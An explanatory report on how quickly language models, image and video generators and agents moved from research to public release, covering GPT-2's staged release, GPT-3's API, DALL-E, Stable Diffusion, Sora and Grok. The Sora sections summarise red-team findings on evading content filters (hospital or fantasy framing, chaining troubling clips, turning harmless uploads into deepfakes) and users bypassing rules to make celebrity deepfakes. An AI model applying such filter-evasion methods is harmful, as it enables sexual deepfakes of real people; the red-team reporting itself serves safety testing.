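# How quickly large language models, AI agents and multimodal systems moved from research to deployment

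## The stages between research and use, and how the time is measured

Large language models, systems that handle images and sound, and software agents went from research papers to everyday products between 2019 and 2026. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts. The speed of that move matters because firms need time to adopt a new system, outside experts need time to test it for dangers, and governments need time to decide whether to regulate it. But a system passes through several stages between the laboratory and the user, some of them out of public sight, so a figure such as "ten months from research to product" means little without the two dates it connects.

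### The systems

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It is built around a neural network, a long chain of calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes how likely each possible word or part of a word is to come next. Software picks one of the likely options, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to build up an answer. Developers train the network by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. A model with only this training will continue any text plausibly, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore usually train it further to follow instructions.

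A multimodal system takes in or produces something besides text. A user might upload a photograph of an engine and ask what is wrong with it, or type a description and get back a picture (OpenAI's DALL-E 3) or a video clip (OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo 3). Some language models are also multimodal. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, processes text, images and audio. Each ability needs its own deployment date, because a company can offer customers a model's text features and hold back the rest.

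An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The user states a goal, and the model writes an action, such as a command to open a file or a web search. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a limit stops it. The model may still produce only text, but the agent as a whole can change program code or complete a purchase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word for AI that plans, adapts over many steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly, for example by hacking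 a website. Agents also make the stages between research and use harder to date, because a developer can build one around a model that has been on sale for months, without any new training.

A model and the product built around it also have separate dates. ChatGPT is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access, and OpenAI has repeatedly changed the models in it since 2022.

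### The dates, and who knows them

Deployment means putting a system to real work, inside or outside the developer's company. Release is narrower and means giving people outside the developer access to the system. Up to seven dates lie between a research result and the point when anyone can download an equally good system.

| Stage | What marks the date | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Published research result | A paper or post describes the method or ability | Everyone |
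| End of training | The developer stops adjusting the weights | The developer |
| Internal use | Staff begin real work with the system | The developer |
| Limited release | Selected customers get access | The developer and those customers; others if someone announces it |
| General release | Members of the public can sign up or download | Everyone |
| Adoption | Actual use passes some stated level | The owner, from its logs; others from surveys and company statements |
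| Open-weight equal | A freely downloadable model performs as well | Anyone who runs the comparison |

The time to first use runs from the publication of a result to its first use in real work, which may be internal. The time to release runs from first use to the day outsiders get access, and it has two values if a limited release precedes the general one. The time to adoption runs from general release until use reaches a stated level, such as a number of weekly users or a share of firms, so for the same product it varies with the level chosen. Replication lag runs from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

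Outsiders can usually date a release because it leaves traces. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists users' reports, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny among them, and observes that internal deployment "generates no such signals". Training is almost as hard to date as internal deployment. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which is compiled from papers, press releases and news reports, notes that developers sometimes give the training time only as "months". The end of training is also poorly defined. After the first long run on text, developers alternate between further tuning and tests until the model meets their specifications, and they often keep tuning it after release. "The end of training" may therefore mean the end of the long run at one company and the last adjustment before launch at another.

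Nearly everything outsiders know about internal use comes from what developers choose to publish. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual period of internal use before release at weeks or months and adds that its exact length is often unknown. According to Anthropic's documents, its staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the period was roughly six months. The only figure the paper gives for GPT-5 is the three weeks of access that METR, an outside evaluator, had before release. OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer, so three weeks is a minimum, and comparing it with GPT-4's six months does not show that the period became eight or nine times shorter.

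California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to publish each model's release date, but the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) list of the act's minimum disclosures includes neither the end of training nor the first day of internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should report on the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of the models they run internally, either publicly or in private reports to regulators.

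Even a general release can have different dates in different countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies sometimes released a model later in Europe than elsewhere, and sometimes did not release it there at all.

### One product, several starting points

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. How long it took to get there depends on which piece of research counts as the beginning.

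The earliest candidate for a starting point is *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Its experiments were on machine translation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) then presented GPT-3, a much larger model that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, with no retraining. GPT-3 was awkward to use because it had been trained to predict the next word, not to follow a user's instructions. OpenAI addressed this with InstructGPT. People wrote example answers to real customers' requests and ranked the outputs of several models. A second network learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI tuned the language model to produce answers that this network would rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that human judges preferred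 a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently (OpenAI, 2022). According to the launch post, the underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, finished training in "early 2022". The post gives no more precise date, and this one refers to the model before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot.

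| Starting point | Date | Time until 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper | 12 June 2017 | 1,997 days (5 years 5 months) |
| GPT-3 paper | 28 May 2020 | 916 days (2 years 6 months) |
| Customers first use an early InstructGPT | January 2021 | 22 to 23 months |
| End of training, GPT-3.5 model | "Early 2022" | Roughly 8 to 11 months |
| InstructGPT announcement | 27 January 2022 | 307 days (10 months) |
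| InstructGPT paper | 4 March 2022 | 271 days (just under 9 months) |

The longest interval is more than seven times the shortest. Every row is accurate, but the rows answer different questions. GPT-3 is probably the best starting point for measuring how much warning the public had, since nobody could have predicted a chatbot for the general public from translation scores. InstructGPT is the better starting point for measuring how fast a company can turn a working method into a product. Computing power can't account for much of the wait after InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the extra training took less than 2% of the computation and data used in the original training run.

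The January 2021 row shows a further difficulty. Customers had been trying versions of InstructGPT for more than a year when OpenAI announced it, so first use came before publication and the time to first use is negative. The end date is also open to interpretation. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a free research preview, and VentureBeat reported at the time that the company had also introduced text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model, that same week. A history of the technology could use either release as the end date, though only ChatGPT became widely known.

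### Two channels of access

With an API (application programming interface), the model's weights stay on the owner's servers, where the model runs. A customer's program sends a request over the internet and receives the answer. With open weights, the owner publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model.

An owner that offers a model through an API keeps a great deal of control over it. When OpenAI finished InstructGPT, it made the new models the default for its API customers. It had trained them partly on requests that customers had typed into an earlier version, after removing personal details. It also reviewed customers' applications before they went live, filtered outputs and watched for misuse. An owner can fix a fault for everyone at once, change its prices and terms, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Customers face some uncertainty as a result,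 because the model their product relies on may change. But although the owner sees the requests, it often knows little about how the answers are used. Other developers can also collect those answers and train a smaller model to imitate them (distillation), and closing the API afterwards does not undo this.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up nearly all of these powers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The company has no log of what people do with their copies, and users can ignore any corrected version it publishes. Users can also remove the safeguards deliberately, or weaken them accidentally by training the model further on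 harmless data. Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internals and let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. Not everyone can run or retrain the largest models, since doing so takes a lot of hardware and skill. Many people use open models through a hosting company's API, in which case the host has the logs and can switch off its own copy.

A release date means different things for an API and for downloadable weights. The owner of an API can later end access and can count its users exactly. Access to released weights has no end date, and nobody can count the copies in use. Download figures omit copies that people pass on and include copies that nobody ever ran.

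### What case histories leave out

Histories of famous systems start from a successful product and trace it back to its research, so they leave out results that never became products. Suppose ten papers in some year look equally promising and one of them leads to a product within twelve months. That product's history will correctly report the short interval. But a regulator who read all ten papers when they came out would have had a one-in-ten chance of picking the right one. Successful cases show how quickly research can become a product, but not how likely a given result is to become one or how long it typically takes.

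A bigger sample doesn't fix this if it includes only released models. GovAI's 375 models all reached the public somewhere. Any such list omits models that, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), may never leave the company that made them. An experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described it as unreleased, so it has a result date but no release date.

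A history written in October 2026 can include a result published in January 2025 only if it became a product within 21 months, while a result from 2017 has had nine years to do so. Recent results that will take longer to become products are not yet counted. A list of cases in date order will therefore tend to show shrinking intervals even if nothing has sped up. A claim of acceleration needs cases that all had the same length of time to become products.

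Systems that companies use internally but never release may also become more important. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and several participants said commercial pressure pushes companies toward release. But if companies do keep these models internal, a history based on release dates will omit some of the most capable systems.

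## GPT-2 and GPT-3: from withheld weights to a paid API

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a coherent page or more, though usually after a few tries. AI labs at the time routinely published their trained models, but OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, and withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

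OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others online. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

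By May the company had settled on a method it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions, studying the effects of each before releasing the next, while selected partners worked with the largest ones in private. The full model came out on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. The Next Web covered it under the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). The table's last column comes from a survey in which researchers at Cornell University, one of the partners, asked people how credible they found each version's text.

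| Published | Weights | Share of full model | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | Not given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI published a technical report with the August version and summarised its lessons in *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019). In one group of readers that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain surveyed at Cornell, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected some of the samples before readers saw them, as a propagandist would, so the 72% probably overstates how credible readers would find GPT-2's unselected output.

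Detecting the model's text was hard. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but in August the accuracy of available methods was only in the low to mid 90s. Its own detector later caught about 95% of the full model's text. Because people write most of the text online, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

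OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* (2019), the post that accompanied the full model, also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The resulting models wrote propaganda for each. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. It had found some talk of using the model for spam and phishing, and it conceded that it couldn't know of every threat.

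OpenAI cited the small increase in credibility score, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason for publishing the full model. That reasoning depends heavily on which versions are already public. The increase from the 355-million-parameter version is 0.84, more than four times as large. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one could justify releasing almost any model in enough small steps.

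Nine months was reasonable for this kind of work, since serious research into a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). However, OpenAI chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, recommended that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, because auditors who depend on the developer may seem to risk losing access if they publish unflattering results.

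### How outsiders rebuilt the model

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying it. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) put the cost of renting 80 graphics processors for a month at around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

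The cost estimate was good. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained a model of the full size using about $50,000 of cloud computing provided by Google. Neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (*OpenGPT-2*, 2019). They followed the description in OpenAI's paper to rebuild the training data, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Their model's scores came close to the original's on most test texts, and they put the weights online. On 20 August OpenAI could still say that nobody had publicly released a model of this size. The press was reporting on the students' copy by 29 August, so it was available at least 68 days before OpenAI's own.

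Connor Leahy's attempt to reproduce GPT-2 was less successful. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI but didn't know every detail of how OpenAI trained GPT-2. In *Addendum* (2019), he reported that his model had a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 8.6 for OpenAI's. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Leahy judged his model no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2 and decided not to release it.

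Most groups that copied GPT-2 did so privately. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. By not releasing their copies, those groups did as much as OpenAI to keep the full-sized model off the internet for six months.

### Precaution or publicity

Some researchers thought OpenAI's handling of GPT-2's release was a publicity stunt. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* reports that some suggested OpenAI had deliberately exaggerated the model's power while breaking the field's custom of sharing models. Howard reported the same complaint from academics, who pointed out that GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier. He agreed about the method but thought they had missed the point, because hardly anyone outside the field had known that a machine could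 write this well.

Hugh Zhang, then at Stanford, made a more careful case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished technologies that do physical damage, such as nuclear weapons, from those that deceive. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against a bomb, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Photo editing, in his example, did little harm after Photoshop made everyone aware that pictures can be faked. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous, since the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase story have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Even so, he accepted a short delay for some deceptive technologies, as long as the developer committed to a release date. I think many readers would object that the Photoshop comparison is weaker for text than for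 pictures, because people worried partly about how much text GPT-2 could produce.

Knowing that machines can write spam does not spare anyone from wading through it.

The students' copy changed the argument over withholding GPT-2. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment.

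The partners used the delay to study GPT-2, but whether it prevented any harm is much less clear. The lack of visible misuse could mean that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, or that nobody was in a position to see the misuse. Neither would be evidence that the delay prevented harm.

### GPT-3 behind an API

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June 2020, 14 days after publishing the paper, OpenAI announced that customers could use the model through an API. This time it had no plan to publish the weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the first stage as a free, two-month private beta.

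OpenAI said that sales from the API would help pay for its research, and it also gave safety as a reason. In a later comment to a US government agency, it quoted its argument from 2020 that an API "feels inherently safer" than open weights, because a company can widen access over time but can't take back a model it has published. Both reasons favored an API, so it is hard to tell from the choice how much weight the company gave to each.

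OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access by 22 September 2020, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). By March 2021 developers had built more than 300 apps on the model, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* (2021). OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, 525 days after the launch, and credited its progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). GPT-3's limited release lasted about twice as long as GPT-2's staged release and, unlike GPT-2's, ended with only OpenAI and its licensees holding copies of the model.

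### Why an API spreads a model quickly

An API lets customers use a model without training it or owning special hardware. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than one graphics processor of the time could hold, so even running the trained model required several. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier's study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated that generating 150 million English words with BLOOM, an open model of similar size, would cost $240 in computing. But an excellent computer science graduate would first need about three months to get the model running. Cottier estimated that generating the same amount with GPT-3 through the API would cost $4,000 and take almost no skill.

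A heavy user would soon recover the cost of those three months. But most firms trying out an idea need far fewer than 150 million words, and an API charges them only for the tokens (words or parts of words) they use. Cottier estimates that 10,000 words from GPT-3 cost about 27 cents, so a team can find out whether the model is useful to it before anyone has to approve a budget.

Adding a model to an existing product through an API is ordinary programming. The software collects some text, adds instructions, sends the request and displays the answer. A developer can build a simple version in days. When OpenAI opened an API for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, on 1 March 2023, its announcement named Snap, Quizlet, Instacart and Shopify as early users. These firms already had millions of users, who could use the model without signing up for anything new. Snap had put its chatbot, My AI,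 into Snapchat two days before the API opened, so it must have had earlier access. The launch dates therefore show how quickly the model reached the public once OpenAI allowed it, but not how long the firms had been building products with it.

An API also makes each new model available to every customer at once. Customers switch by changing the model's name in their requests, or do nothing if the owner changes the default. They still have to check that their products work as before, but they don't have to buy, install or retrain anything.

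### What the owner keeps and the researcher loses

OpenAI set rules for GPT-3 that it could not have enforced on someone who had downloaded GPT-2. It said at the launch that it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* (2020). When the waiting list ended, the company kept its right to review and monitor apps and added a free content filter for developers, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) reported. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still had no access, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

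The API gave outside researchers much less access than GPT-2's released weights had. Anyone with the weights could look inside the network, retrain it on extremist texts as the Middlebury group did, or test whether retraining helped its output escape detectors. A researcher with an ordinary API account sees only the model's answers and can retrain it only if the owner offers that option, on the owner's terms. The owner can log every test, and once it changes or withdraws the model, nobody outside can repeat the experiment. Requests from researchers studying how a model might be misused may also look just like the misuse that the owner has promised to stop.

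### Falling prices

The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen fast. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a drop by a factor of about 286. Much of the drop came early. Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* (2023), noted that gpt-3.5-turbo cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, which had been the most powerful GPT-3 model until then and had been on sale for only about three months.

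The Stanford figures imply that prices fell roughly 19-fold per year. In 2025, Epoch AI compared prices across several tests and levels of ability and found a median fall of 50-fold per year. The range was 9-fold to 900-fold, so the median is a poor guide to how fast the price of any particular ability fell.

The cost of finishing a task can move differently from the price per token, because it also depends on how many tokens the task uses. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. Agents use even more, since their software usually resends the whole history of the task to the model at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to that history, a single question uses 2,000 tokens of input, but a 50-step task uses 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million. That is 1,275 times as many, enough to outweigh the 286-fold fall in price.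 Discounts for repeated text reduce the effect. Customers also tend to move to newer, more expensive models, so a firm's bill can rise even while the price of last year's level of ability falls sharply.

### How long others took to match GPT-3

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, but competitors soon caught up. Cottier found that Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so anyone relying on public announcements would have put the gap at 19 months.

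Researchers without a rich employer waited longer for a comparable model. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper by Cottier's count. It scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, just close enough for Cottier to count it as equally good. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and he estimated that hundreds to thousands could get access. As late as 15 November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, he was 90% confident that no clearly better model was available for anyone to download immediately.

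According to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), until OPT-175B was released in May 2022, developers mostly reached GPT-3's level through incremental research, modifying the published method and training their own models. He identified nine such models, none with widely accessible weights. After that, the main route was replication combined with open publication, because everyone who could download a replica could use it. Independent discovery seems to have played little part. Cottier guessed that without the published papers, another group would have needed about six more months to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind them, which predict how much a model improves with size, data and computing.

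The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was getting enough computing power, followed by finding skilled people. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, which was cheaper partly because Meta had newer chips. Even the cheaper run cost 34 times as much as the Brown students' copy of GPT-2. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

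Google and DeepMind already had the computers and the engineers. In Cottier's view, they lacked only the knowledge that such a model was worth building, which they got from the GPT-3 paper. If he is right, the API protected OpenAI's weights but did little to slow its strongest rivals. Publishing the paper later might have slowed them more. Cottier estimated that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind had held back the Gopher paper for nine, and he thought both delays had probably slowed others significantly. He acknowledged that many of his figures could be off by a factor of several and that they rest on a few models of one kind.

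## Image and video generators: from DALL-E and Stable Diffusion to Sora

Image generators were much smaller than GPT-3. In August 2022, anyone with a good gaming PC could download Stable Diffusion for free and run it, while OpenAI was still admitting people to DALL-E 2 from a waiting list.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a captioned picture, add random noise to it and have a neural network predict the noise. If ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the network's prediction, training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of ‖ε − ε̂‖², the total squared error. The amount of noise varies between examples, so the network learns to clean up everything from faint grain to almost pure static.

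To make a new picture, the software starts with random noise. The network estimates the noise, the software removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat 25 to 1,000 times. To guide this process with the prompt, a second network turns the words into lists of numbers. At each step, a mechanism called cross-attention gives the most weight to the words most relevant to each region of the picture. In "a red ball on green grass", the word "red" should mostly affect the region that is turning into a ball.

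Doing all this on raw pixels takes a lot of computing power. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that training the best pixel-based models could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Making 50,000 pictures took about five days, or nearly nine seconds per picture, on an A100, an expensive data-centre chip.

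Latent diffusion models generate pictures in compressed form. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers and the other rebuilds the picture from the grid. The diffusion model works only on the small grid, in what researchers call latent space, and the second network turns the finished grid into pixels in one pass. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this kind, shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, while its compressed version contains 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. The compression mostly discards fine detail that people barely notice.

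Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory at its public release, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. GPT-3's weights alone take up about 50 times as much.

### Two routes to the public

| Date | OpenAI's DALL-E | Latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2021 | OpenAI announces the first DALL-E | |
| 20 December 2021 | | Latent diffusion paper, with trained models to download |
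| 6 April 2022 | OpenAI previews DALL-E 2 to selected users | |
| 20 July 2022 | OpenAI starts inviting a million people from the waiting list | |
| 10 August 2022 | | Stable Diffusion opens to researchers |
| 22 August 2022 | | Anyone can download the weights |
| 28 September 2022 | OpenAI drops the waiting list | |
| 3 November 2022 | Developers get an API | |

The first DALL-E built pictures piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, and OpenAI never opened it to the public. DALL-E 2, a diffusion model, went from preview to open sign-up in 175 days, while Stable Diffusion took 245 days to go from paper to public weights. These figures don't show that OpenAI's closed approach was faster, because OpenAI already had a finished system at the preview, whereas the 245 days include turning a research method into a much better model. Counting from the first DALL-E, OpenAI took 631 days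 to open sign-up to everyone.

The 245 days also overstate how long skilled users waited, because Rombach and colleagues published trained models with their paper. Anyone who could set one up could generate pictures in December 2021. Rombach, then at LMU Munich, later led the work on Stable Diffusion with Patrick Esser of the video company Runway, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI, a start-up, backed the project and released the model.

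The two developers handled safety differently. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own computers, as it had GPT-3. Stability AI limited its model to researchers for only 12 days before releasing it to the public. When just over a thousand researchers had access, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported criticism that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures and toxic content. The public version had a filter on by default, but Stability AI said users could readily adjust it. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, thought the crucial difference from DALL-E was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing".

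### Whether Stable Diffusion hurried OpenAI

OpenAI dropped DALL-E's waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion's weights became public. The timing suggests but does not prove that the release prompted the change. A comment from the day of the change, reproduced in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022), said that DALL-E had had no equal at launch but had since "missed the boat". OpenAI also had less reason to keep a waiting list once anyone could download a similar model without a filter, because the list then protected people less.

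Stable Diffusion's release can't have caused OpenAI's decision to speed up access to DALL·E, because the decision came first. In April OpenAI was admitting about 1,000 people a week, a rate at which a million invitations would have taken 19 years. On 20 July it announced that it would invite a million people "over the coming weeks" (OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022)). That was by far the biggest change of pace, and it came 33 days before Stable Diffusion's public release and three weeks before even researchers had the model. OpenAI may have expected competition, since the latent diffusion paper had been out for seven months and another generator, Midjourney, was attracting users.

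At most, then, the release brought forward the final step, from mass invitations to open sign-up. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI attributed that step to lessons from real use, filters that were better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, and new ways to detect misuse. Competition could also have mattered. GPT-3's waiting list had lasted three times as long as DALL-E 2's, but OpenAI had less experience of running such a service in 2020, so the comparison doesn't settle the question either.

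DALL-E had more than 1.5 million users when OpenAI ended its waitlist and more than 3 million when the API opened 36 days later, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Over the same period, the number of images they made each day rose from 2 million to over 4 million.

Small dating errors can easily undermine such arguments. The timeline in OpenAI's own September post wrongly puts the July beta in June and the first DALL-E in December 2020. Dating the beta a month early matters little in a history of the technology, but it would nearly double the gap between the beta and Stable Diffusion.

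### Sora: ten months of preparation, seven months as an app

OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, on 15 February 2024 and released it on 9 December, 298 days later. Sora is also a diffusion model. It processes many frames at once, which helps keep a person or object looking the same when they go out of view and return.

OpenAI had testers try a version without the product's safeguards in early 2024. From September to December, outside red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations while OpenAI was still building the safeguards. More than 300 early users, many of them artists, also made over 500,000 requests over nine months. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes several weaknesses that the red teamers found:

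- Setting a request in a hospital or a fantasy world weakened the safeguards against sexual content.
- A tester could take the most troubling clip from one attempt and use it as the starting point for the next, eventually getting videos that no single prompt would have produced.
- Users could upload a harmless picture and turn it into erotic material or a deepfake, a realistic fake of a real person.

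OpenAI tightened its filters in response. It tested the finished system on roughly 200 prohibited requests for nudity and suggestive content, and the system blocked 97.59% of them, so about five got through.

The main red-teaming campaign took up only about three months of the ten-month wait, so testing alone can't explain it. The Decoder (2024) reported that in November 2024 a group of testers gave outsiders access to Sora to protest what they called unpaid development work. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback.

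OpenAI released Sora only to adults and left out the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Most users couldn't make videos of people while the company watched for misuse, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024).

Sora 2 came out on 30 September 2025, 295 days after the first version, with sound and a social app for sharing the clips. OpenAI again used outside testers, but its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives neither their number nor the dates of their work, so readers can't tell how long the testing lasted. The card reports that, in tests with adversarial prompts, the safeguards stopped 98.4% of sexual videos using a real person's likeness. At that rate, 16,000 of every million similar attempts would succeed.

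OpenAI first offered the Sora app through limited invitations. It blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through cameo, a feature that let users record themselves and choose who could use their likeness. TechInformed (2026), citing OpenAI's changelog, reported that developers got an API on 6 October, six days after the app launched.

The Sora app passed a million downloads in about ten days, faster than ChatGPT's app had. Users also got around its rules and made deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams, whose daughters publicly asked people to stop. OpenAI then tightened its rules on celebrities, which made the app less appealing, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, and the app earned an estimated $2.1 million from purchases in its lifetime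 (iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*).

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026. The app and website shut on 26 April, 208 days after Sora 2's release, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) gives 24 September as the API's end date. Stability AI could not have withdrawn Stable Diffusion this way. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding tools and business customers. More recently, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI might bring Sora back.

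### Grok and the edit button

Sora's app had to build its user base through downloads. Elon Musk's company xAI instead added image editing to X, the social network it owns, which already had users and billions of photographs they had posted for other reasons.

Musk promoted Grok's new image-editing tool on 25 December 2025. Users could click "Edit Image" on any picture on X and type the change they wanted, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, returned an altered version. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that X did not notify the person in the picture, and PiunikaWeb (2025) reported the same day that users could not opt out. The button seems to have reached the phone app slightly before the website, so the launch date could be off by a day or so. Users could also reply to someone's post and ask Grok for an edit, which Grok's account then posted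 publicly.

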